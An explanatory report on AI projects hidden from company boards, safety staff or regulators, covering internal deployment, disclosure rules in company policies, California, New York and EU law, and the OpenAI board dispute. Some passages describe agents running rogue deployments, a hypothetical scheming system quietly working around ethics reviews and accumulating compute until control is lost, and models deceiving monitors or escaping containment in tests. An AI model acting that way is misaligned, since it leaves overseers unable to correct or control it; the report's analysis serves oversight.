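# AI agent projects hidden from a developer's own board, safety staff or regulators

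## What it means to hide an AI project inside a company

AI companies use their own systems before anyone else does, and some of those systems never reach a customer. A company's directors, its safety staff and, increasingly, public authorities have a right to know about parts of this work. An AI project is hidden when the people running it conceal all of it, or something important about it, from these groups.

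### Agents, frontier models and internal use

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and a goal, which takes many steps with little human direction. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines agents by the fact that a language model determines the actions, their order and their number during the work. An agent doing a financial analyst's job might query a database, fetch market data, run a calculation and email the result, without anyone scripting that sequence. Some runs take a handful of steps and others take thousands. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that tools determine what an agent can act on, but its independence depends on how people configure it. It can be set to stop for a person's approval at most steps or to carry on alone, and an outsider can easily miss a change in that setting.

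A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Some laws define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system for real work inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must be operational rather than under construction. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out models that a company both sells and uses itself. It would count any model that does privileged work for its developer, such as AI research or generating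 training data, whether or not outsiders can use it too. The narrower definition is the usual one, but the objection matters to anyone looking for concealed work, because being able to buy a model doesn't show customers what the company does with its own copy.

A company's internal copy of a model may also behave differently from the version customers use. Kwon and Casper report that frontier companies often use "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. An internal system can also have permissions that no customer would get, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs.

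Three groups oversee such work. The board of directors supervises the executives but depends largely on them for information. Safety reviewers are employees who run the checks a model must pass before a particular use or release. Regulators are public authorities with a statutory right to information. California and New York, for example, have passed laws requiring large developers to send confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use of their models.

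### When a project counts as hidden

A project is hidden when three conditions hold together:

1. Some body has a right to the information, whether from a law, a company rule or a promise.
2. The fact is material, which is to say that knowing it could change what that body decides or demands.
3. Someone deliberately leaves the fact out or misstates it.

The hidden fact may be the project's existence, or it may be the purpose, capabilities or use of a project that everyone has heard of. If any of the conditions is not met, the case is different and calls for a different response.

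Executives who keep a training run from the press and competitors, but describe it fully to the board, safety reviewers and any regulator entitled to know about it, are protecting a trade secret. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies have grounds for this, because details of how a developer divides its computing capacity could reveal its research strategy or alert rivals to a new model well before release. They propose that developers publish high-level summaries and pass the sensitive details to auditors and regulators through secure channels. If that works, commercial confidentiality is a poor excuse for withholding information from an outside body that can keep it confidential, and a worse one for withholding it from the company's own directors.

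Hiding a project requires intent, so a failure that nobody has noticed does not count. The evaluation organisation METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. For its pilot assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risks from agents used inside their companies. Those agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, according to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Nobody would be hiding such a deployment from the board, because nobody would know about it. If a manager found out and decided to keep quiet, it would become a hidden project. An investigator therefore has to establish who knew and when, as well as what was running.

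Hiding a project is hardest to distinguish from honest disagreement over what is worth reporting, because the rules leave so much room for disagreement. Kwon and Casper note that the California and New York statutes attach duties to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment at all. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February, adding tools as it goes. By March the system may be substantially more capable, even though no single change met the company's own test for disclosure.

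That example does not prove bad faith. Better evidence would be a gap between what staff told one another about the system and what they told the oversight body, because a team that sincerely believes it has no duty to report has little reason to hide that belief. Similar arguments recur in the dispute over what OpenAI's leaders told its board and safety reviewers.

### The forms it takes

The simplest way to hide an AI project is to give it to a separate team whose existence nobody reports. Stix and colleagues sort internal access by breadth, from the whole company to selected teams to a few people at the top. In the narrowest cases, the chief executive and other senior executives have access but the board does not, or only the chief executive has access. These are possibilities rather than findings, because companies publish little about their practices. Narrow access can be a safety measure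 because it limits who could misuse the system, but it also leaves fewer people who can say what the system is for.

A small, secretive team is not in itself a sign of concealment. The best-known example is the group at the aircraft maker Lockheed that later became known as the Skunk Works. In June 1943 the US Army told Lockheed that it urgently needed a jet fighter, and the engineer Kelly Johnson picked a small group to build one. They worked in a rented circus tent, according to Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy*. They could not discuss the project outside the group and were warned to be careful how they answered the phone. They built the aircraft in 143 days. The formal contract arrived only in October, four months after work had begun. To someone in another department this could have looked like an unauthorised project, but the customer had asked for the aircraft and given the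 go-ahead.

Lockheed Martin's *Kelly's 14 Rules* sets out how Johnson wanted such projects to run. The manager was to restrict the number of people involved "in an almost vicious manner" and strictly control outsiders' access. But the manager was to report to a division president or higher, and a monthly cost review was to cover projected costs as well as money already spent. Johnson wanted few reports but a thorough record of important work. He also recommended that each specification include a section stating which important military requirements the team would knowingly not meet, and why. Because the customer would read that section, the team would not be hiding the unmet requirements.

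The same habits lasted into the F-117 stealth fighter programme, according to *Skunk Works Lessons Learned* (Nicolai, 1997), an account from inside the company. The team reviewed the programme weekly, held formal reviews with the Air Force every six weeks to three months, and talked to it openly every day. These are Lockheed's own accounts, and a customer who wants the aircraft is a friendlier overseer than a regulator. Still, Lockheed kept its team small and closed while reporting regularly to the Air Force, so an AI company cannot justify silence towards its board by saying that a sensitive project needs such a team.

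A project can also escape notice without a secret team if the company uses the system only in-house. When a product is released, users complain, researchers run tests, and journalists and rivals take an interest, all outside the developer's control. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use draws no such scrutiny, so regulators cannot independently determine which systems exist. Public catalogues do not fill this gap. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the technical and safety features of agents, excludes company-internal products. Kwon and Casper observe that, under a proposed federal law on AI risk evaluation, a company could breach its duty to take part for years, and the authorities would find out only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

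Developers commonly use AI systems internally for long periods before release, and this is mostly innocent. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it and held back its Voice Engine system for more than a year, partly for safety research. This becomes concealment only when someone uses the lack of a release to keep a material fact from a body with a right to know it.

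In the remaining form, everybody knows the project exists, but its description is wrong. Most oversight relies on a declared purpose, which is what the project's owners tell an oversight body it is for. That purpose may be false from the start, but probably more often it was once true. Suppose reviewers approve an agent to suggest code edits, and a year later it writes the code, merges it and launches training runs, still under its old name. This can happen without anyone making a decision that felt like starting a new project. Kwon and Casper describe how a single assessed system can fork into variants for different purposes, and how a model can pass from experiment to daily reliance without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. Many outdated descriptions will be due to neglect, but it becomes concealment when an owner knows the description is wrong, knows that reviewers rely on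 it and doesn't correct it.

### Motives

Speed is the simplest motive. A safety review takes time, and it may end in a refusal.

Competition also encourages secrecy. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a company with exclusive use of a system that accelerates research has a strong reason to keep it to itself, since selling access would give competitors the same tool. Stix and colleagues add that developers may see the race to human-level AI as winner-takes-all. Competition alone explains only secrecy towards competitors, but fear of leaks can extend that secrecy to the board and the safety staff. Each additional person who knows might talk, and Stix and colleagues think it conceivable that executives would restrict access for that reason.

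People may also want to avoid a review or a legal duty because they expect an unwelcome answer. Charnock and colleagues concede that reporting that agents work with a high degree of autonomy or little human oversight could attract regulatory scrutiny, and careful drafting cannot remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads. They reply that disclosure still benefits the developer, which can then fix problems before they lead to incidents or enforcement actions. That argument is persuasive for a company over several years, but weaker for a manager with a launch date next month, who would bear the delay personally and share the later benefit with everyone else.

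A promise to build only narrow tools, meaning AI for a single kind of task, would give a company another reason to hide a project. Under such a promise, any general-purpose agent project is a breach, so reporting it honestly means admitting the breach. If competitors have made the same promise and keep it, the company that cheats also gains more than it would in an open race. The project is easy to misdescribe, because a general agent that spends its first months designing chips looks, on paper, like a chip-design tool. Stix and colleagues reasonably leave small specialised systems out of their primer because limited abilities make severe harm less likely. Reviewers who reason the same way will look less closely at anything labelled "narrow", which gives a company an incentive to use that label for a general project.

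### Why the matter is pressing

Developers already hand much of their own work to AI. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. They also cite OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Agents that help build the next model can affect every later system, so a concealed project of this sort could do harm far out of proportion to its budget.

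Stix and colleagues describe two hypothetical scenarios of what could follow if nobody governs internal deployment. In one, people lose control of the AI systems that do AI research. A company uses a system to improve its research, which produces a better system, and that system takes over the work and repeats the cycle. In a rough calculation, they assume that algorithmic efficiency normally triples in a year, so that the same performance then takes a third of the training computation, and that AI systems doing the research raise the yearly improvement to ninefold. A normal year's progress would then take six months, because 9^½ = 3. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but making a year's progress in six months is doubling it. Staff would have less and less time to test each system before its successor arrived.

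The danger is greater if one of the systems is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. In one illustration, a system assigned to improve AI research first cuts training costs to a third, and its developers, pleased, give it more autonomy. When ethics reviews and legal delays get in its way, it quietly works around them, and each success reinforces the habit. Eventually it has gathered so much computing capacity and influence over its successors that its developers may be unable to regain control.

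In the other scenario, the threat comes from people. An executive and a few trusted researchers obtain unrestricted access to the company's next system and use it to accumulate power, either by design or because aims that began harmlessly gradually widen. In the extreme case they overthrow an elected government. Ordinary corporate abuse needs many participants and leaves a paper trail, whereas here agents could do the participants' work. The system might also improve through better software alone, and outsiders who watch for new data centres would then see nothing unusual. Inside the company, however, the agents would still occupy chips, and an investigator with access could ask who was using them.

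The executive's scheme fully qualifies as a hidden project. Loss of control can happen without anyone hiding anything, but safety reviewers cannot test a system for scheming if they don't know it exists.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios on 24 November that staff at both companies are arguing over how much to keep in-house. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described unreleased models far more powerful than anything either company had put on the market. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and that internal tests had shown the models to be difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased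 models had been behind the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Staff and outside researchers were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded directly to the proposal, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said that the company was responsible for its models from training onward, including when it used them itself, that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

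Mills's anonymous sources describe a debate that many employees know about. The article contains no allegation that either company hid a model from its board, its safety staff or a regulator, but it does show that people inside both companies are seriously considering keeping their strongest systems for internal use permanently. Those systems would never have the public release that now exposes a model to outside testing, so oversight would depend on what the company reported and what its own reviewers could find.

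## What must be disclosed about AI used only inside the company

To judge whether someone hid a project, an investigator has to work out which rules applied at the time, who was entitled to what information, and by when. For a model used only inside the company, those rules come from the company's own safety policy and a few laws, most of them very new.

### Company policies

Several leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will assess and respond to dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 Stix and colleagues recommended that developers explicitly extend these frameworks to internal deployment. Before anyone used a system internally, the developer would test it for scheming and give cleared staff and government agencies a written account of its capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's framework now covers internal deployment, but most of the reporting comes after deployment.

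Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models, as well as any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report, either through automated research or through "high-stakes misalignment", which means sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily. Any internal model deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model could pose such greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of them.

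Except in the case of fully autonomous research, these duties begin only when the company itself judges that a model is significantly riskier than its predecessors. The company may also already be using the model during the 30 days. In its next Risk Report, however, it must review any decision since the last report to deploy an in-scope model internally, explain how it made that decision, and consider whether the decision still looks reasonable. If an investigator finds a model doing autonomous research but no written account of the decision to deploy it, the missing account needs an explanation.

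Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on any deployment that depends on it. They then promptly send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. The directors therefore normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. The executives need explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's systems add little to the danger that other developers' systems already pose.

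Two further provisions make it harder to leave a model out. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and some of them would probably notice if a system they worked with was missing. The trust has had a right to regular briefings since April and can request an external review, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

At OpenAI, the duties depend on how capable a model is. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. A model that reaches High must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies the development rule regardless of deployment plans, so it covers Critical models kept in-house.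 The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. For a model at either threshold, an investigator would look for the group's recommendation, the leadership's answer and evidence that the committee saw both.

At both companies, as at most companies, executives make the decisions and directors oversee them. An executive who keeps a project out of the internal process therefore probably keeps it from the board as well.

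These rules also change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Anyone judging a past decision needs the text in force when it was made.

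Californian law penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, so a promise in a voluntary policy may be binding there, depending on which document the company has adopted to satisfy the statute. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with Californian and European rules, and Anthropic also deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

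### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States (*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The statute defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, 2025).

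That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, under the threshold, and then spends another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning to turn it into a research agent. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the agent runs on a frontier model even though neither stage would have qualified alone. Someone checking a company's list of covered models should therefore add up the operations from every stage of each model's training. A company also becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

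Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. They must publish a framework, which must include how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

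The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company. The statute does not define that word, so it is unclear exactly when the review is due. A large developer's most important duty here is to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This duty applies however extensive or limited that use is.

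A developer has two better defences. The duty is to summarise "any assessment", so a company that has not assessed a project has nothing to summarise, although it may be breaching its own framework. A developer may also replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing, so an investigator should ask for any such notice before calling a summary late.

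The public learns much less. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, but the Act defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so they don't have to publish one for a model used only inside the company.

SB 53 also requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The reporting form includes a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. Because the definition concerns deception by the model, a manager who deceives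 the safety reviewers does not create a reportable incident.

The provision that comes closest to addressing concealment by people bans materially false or misleading statements. It covers all frontier developers' statements about catastrophic risk and their management of it, and large developers' statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A summary that describes three internal agents but omits the most dangerous one could be misleading. If the company sends nothing, the state would more naturally pursue it for failing to transmit a required document.

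The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the penalties. A fine that size seems unlikely to deter a company that thinks a secret project will put it ahead of its competitors, though several violations could add up and the publicity might cost more than the fine.

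The Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and the federal government. This exception could matter for secret work, because a team that says a government contract prevents it from reporting may be telling the truth. An investigator would have to read the contract to find out.

### New York's RAISE Act

When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, first signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations without enough specificity, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 changed the Act substantially and brought it close to California's law, with the same computation and revenue thresholds. The Act takes effect on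 1 January 2027, so a company that keeps something from New York's regulator before then is not breaking it.

The main addition in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, is a registration requirement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file at a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if its contents materially change or the model's ownership changes. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, significant owners and three contacts.

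Nothing on that list describes a model. But the statement must also include anything else the office requires, and the office could require an inventory of internal systems. A developer that then left out a project would be filing false information with a regulator. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, another law firm's guide, puts the penalty for failing to keep an accurate statement on file at $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees and costs.

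Incident reports are due within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to have a reasonable belief that one has. This helps investigators because a company cannot gain time by delaying a formal determination. If engineers were discussing the relevant facts on Monday, the report was arguably due by Thursday, even if the official finding is dated later.

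New York, like California, requires large developers to send quarterly summaries of internal risk, but in New York the office must agree to any other schedule. The office may also share the summaries with other public bodies, including the state's Attorney General, who can sue. California's equivalent clause mentions incident reports and employees' reports but not the summaries. New York's fines for breaching the reporting duties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Like California, New York reserves such fines for large developers, so a smaller developer that breaks the ban on false statements doesn't face them.

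The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Unlike California's law, it has no whistleblower protections.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act was written around products, and how it applies to internal use depends on several provisions read together. One event that can trigger the Act is "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for one's own use. Kwon and Casper accept the reading that a company puts a system into service when it starts using it for real work inside the EU, even if no customer ever sees it.

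Two exclusions in the Act could apply to AI used only inside a company. The first covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. On Kwon and Casper's reading, this exclusion ends once the system is in operational use, so a company could not claim it for an agent that staff already depend on. The second covers systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. It would exempt a model that researchers created to study deception in a laboratory, but probably not an agent that helps build the company's next commercial model, because that is product development. An investigator would therefore need to know what the company does with an agent's results, not just whether it is labelled a "research agent".

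These rules concern AI systems, meaning the model together with its tools and interface. The duties that matter most for frontier developers concern general-purpose models and apply only when a company places a model on the market. Under a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's binding articles, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Since an internal agent needs tools and connections to be useful, Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models in real use would be covered. No court has tested that reading, and a company with good lawyers would contest it.

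The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the detailed duties, which bind the companies that sign it. For models with systemic risk, the Act's category for those that could cause the most serious harm, signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including when its computing power or access to tools changes significantly. They must report serious incidents even if the model is never released. They must also keep a Safety and Security Framework that describes their processes in general terms. When they place a model on the market, they must write a Model Report covering its capabilities and evaluation results. They must update that report if the model's capabilities change materially, which the Code says might happen when a model gains access to additional tools.

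Kwon and Casper say that for purely internal models European regulators mainly receive the general framework, because a company must submit a Model Report only when it places a model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their argument about the recital. If putting an internal agent into service counts as placing its model on the market, the company should have to submit the Model Report as well. If it doesn't count, most of the other model duties may not apply either. A regulator that wants to see more should argue that it does count, but until someone settles the question, a company could withhold a Model Report in good faith.

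### Federal proposals

No federal statute imposes similar disclosure requirements. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It went to the Senate's commerce committee and had not become law when Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) on request, which is much more than the states receive.

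The bill punishes noncompliance by banning the developer from deploying its model, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company that used a model trained with 10²⁶ operations only to automate its own research would arguably have to comply, but the ban would not affect it.

A different proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, appeared in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that it would freeze state AI laws for three years and force the most powerful laboratories to open up their models. Its frontier provisions closely follow those of California and New York, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety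 yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override state laws so broadly. The danger for anyone looking for hidden projects is that Congress could suspend existing duties before their replacements work.

For now, the federal government relies on companies to cooperate. Days before the draft appeared, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary agency reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. Because the reviews are voluntary, a company with something to hide could decline to take part.

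### One agent over thirteen weeks

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps common to these laws. The laws' scope is unclear, they assess changing systems at fixed points in time, and regulators can obtain details only if they already know what to ask for.

Suppose a large developer with offices in California, New York and the EU starts using a research agent on Monday 4 January 2027. The agent runs on a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company has signed the European Code and releases neither the agent nor the model. In the first week the agent reads code and suggests experiments. By the fourth week it can edit experimental code, by the eighth it launches training runs, and by the twelfth it directs other agents and no longer waits for anyone's approval.

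The company must file its disclosure statement with New York before the work begins, but it need not amend the statement as the agent gains permissions unless the office has asked for such details. In Europe, the agent has arguably been in service since the first week. In both states, the company's framework must provide for a review before "extensive" internal use. The eighth week seems a sensible date for that review, since an agent that launches training runs is part of how the company builds models, but a lawyer could argue for the twelfth.

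At the end of March, California and New York should each receive a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the company assessed the agent only in January, the summary could be accurate for the January version but out of date by March. Under a policy like Anthropic's, the agent would come into scope when it began large-scale, fully autonomous research in the twelfth week, and the company would publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it was in scope. In the worst case, the public would read about the agent in late April. Under the federal bill, the Department of Energy could request everything from the start, but it would have had no particular reason to do so.

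An incident would require the developer to report sooner. If the agent deceived its monitors in the ninth week in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would have to tell New York within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but neither report would be due if the agent behaved well.

The unclear scope is a smaller problem in the two states than in Europe, where a company can dispute whether the model duties apply at all. In the states, the undefined word "extensive" delays an internal review, but the company must still send the regulator quarterly summaries, however limited the agent's use. The number of operations used to train the model can matter more than either question. Tools and permissions don't add to that number, so if the company had trained the model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the same agent with the same powers would have fallen outside both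 state laws.

The fixed assessments are a bigger problem. Both states ask the company to describe how it decides that a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, and the European Code relies on the provider to notice that its earlier safety case no longer holds. Suppose an agent becomes 3% more capable each week on some internal measure, and the company reassesses it only when a version is at least 10% more capable than the previous week's. The company would never reassess, even though after thirteen weeks the agent would be about 47% more capable (1.03¹³ ≈ 1.47). If the company instead compared each version with the last one it assessed, it would reassess in the fourth week (1.03⁴ ≈ 1.13). An investigator reading a company's reassessment rule should first check which earlier version it uses for comparison, because a rule that compares each version only with the one before may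 never require a new assessment.

When someone is deliberately hiding a project, the most serious gap is that regulators need to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts about a system to establish its authority over that system, but cannot demand those facts until it has established its authority. Registration partly solves this by identifying the developers, which is probably the easier part because few companies can afford to train models on this scale and most of them are famous. It is harder to learn which systems each company runs internally, and neither state law currently requires a list.

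### Summaries or raw data

Both states receive summaries, without the evaluation results, methods or incident logs behind them. Kwon and Casper object that officials must rely on the company's account because neither law provides an independent way to check it.

One decent reason for asking for less is security. Foreign intelligence services may want a company's strongest internal models, and an agency holding detailed test results would give them another place to steal from. Both laws therefore restrict who in the agency may read the reports on internal use and exempt them from public records requests. California's legislature found that making such information public could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That finding justifies keeping the reports from the public, but it doesn't explain why the regulator should see only a summary.

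Protecting trade secrets is another reason to limit disclosure. So is the burden on developers, who would have to prepare the data, and on the agencies, which would need experts to interpret it. An emergency office might well understand less from every log of thousands of agent runs than from ten clear pages.

Other industries have dealt with these difficulties. Nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. Kwon and Casper take this as evidence that a regulator can verify what companies report and still protect their secrets. The comparison favours their argument a little too much, since a reactor's design changes far more slowly than an AI agent's, but it undermines the claim that companies must disclose only summaries to preserve confidentiality.

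A summary is a poor way to discover a hidden project, because the people hiding it may well supply the information. But it documents what the company told the state on a particular date, and an investigator who later obtains the underlying records can use any discrepancy as evidence. This only works if those records survive. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but that rule does not cover the evaluations behind the confidential summaries. One remedy Kwon and Casper discuss is a duty to keep auditable records of changes, evaluations and incidents, with regular access for inspectors. The sensitive data could then stay on the company's premises, which would answer most of the security objection, though the agency would still need staff who could interpret it.

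### Who is entitled to what

| Body | Right to information | Trigger | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports, the executives' decisions and internal feedback | Approval of a report, every three to six months | An internal model that the company has not judged significantly riskier than earlier ones, unless it does large-scale autonomous research |
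| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board committee | The group reviews safeguards; the committee oversees the leadership's decision | High capability before deployment; Critical capability during development | A project whose owners never bring it to the group |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | Every three months or another reasonable schedule; 15 days after discovering an incident | Models at or below 10²⁶ operations, changes between assessments, and the data behind the summaries |
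| New York's Department of Financial Services, from 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement, summaries and incident reports | Before developing or operating a model; every three months or an agreed schedule; 72 hours for incidents | The same as in California, and models with no link to New York |
| European regulators | Safety framework and serious incidents; Model Reports if the model counts as placed on the market | Putting a system into service, on the wider reading; material changes; serious incidents | Purely scientific systems, changes that the provider considers immaterial, and possibly the details of any internal-only model |
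| US Department of Energy, under the 2025 bill | Code, training data and model weights | A request from the department | Any internal system that the department does not know to ask about |

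## The dispute over what OpenAI's board and safety reviewers were told

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed its president, Greg Brockman, from the board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) quotes the directors' explanation that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job. Staff threatened to leave en masse, and on 21 November OpenAI agreed to take both men back. This is the best-documented dispute at any AI company over what executives told the people overseeing them. Much of the evidence is public only because Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left in 2018, sued OpenAI in 2024, and lawyers questioned many of the participants under oath.

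The board of OpenAI's nonprofit and the Deployment Safety Board both had a right to the information. The nonprofit's board oversaw the for-profit company that built and sold the models. The Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with its investor Microsoft, reviewed models before release. State and European disclosure duties for AI developers did not apply yet, so these rights came from the directors' job of supervising the chief executive and from OpenAI's own review process.

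The quality of the evidence varies. Some of it is testimony from witnesses about conversations they took part in, some comes from interviews, and some claims appear only in a journalist's reconstruction. Even sworn testimony can be secondhand, and a witness who truthfully reports what a colleague told her may be repeating the colleague's mistake.

The main published account of the events of 2022 is an extract from a book by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*. In *OpenAI #12*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called it by far the best-researched piece on the firing and thought it settled most of the important questions. Mowshowitz is not a neutral judge, since he had already accused Altman's allies of spreading a false story about the board.

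### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, one of the directors who later dismissed Altman, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that he had not told the board in advance about the launch or other key decisions. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Toner was not under oath, but as a board member she knew firsthand what the board had been told.

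Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the company had released ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she had reasons to want his lawsuit to succeed. But Toner had made the same complaint two years earlier, so it is hard to dismiss as something Zilis produced for the trial.

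Altman has rejected the general charge of dishonesty, but in his reported testimony he does not specifically address the ChatGPT launch. He could argue that hardly anyone foresaw how popular ChatGPT would become, and that an executive could honestly have thought the launch too minor to bring to the board. That defence would fail if the directors had asked to be told about every public release.

The directors lost the chance to ask questions or request a delay before the launch. They could still ask about it afterwards, since nobody can keep a public product secret for long.

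### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The second complaint concerns a financial interest. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, the directors were surprised to learn that Altman himself owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. This meant that OpenAI's own investors would not share in the fund's profits. Altman replied that he did not benefit from the fund.

Altman may have been right about that, since a person can legally own a fund without taking any of its profits. But the directors complained that they hadn't known he owned the fund. Their job includes deciding whether a chief executive has a conflict of interest, and they can't do that if they learn about the interest by accident. Even an owner who earns nothing may have some control over where the money goes.

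Legal documents record who owned the fund, but the public evidence on what Altman told the directors is secondhand. To show deliberate concealment, an investigator would need further evidence, such as a declaration of interests that left out the fund or a false answer to a director's direct question.

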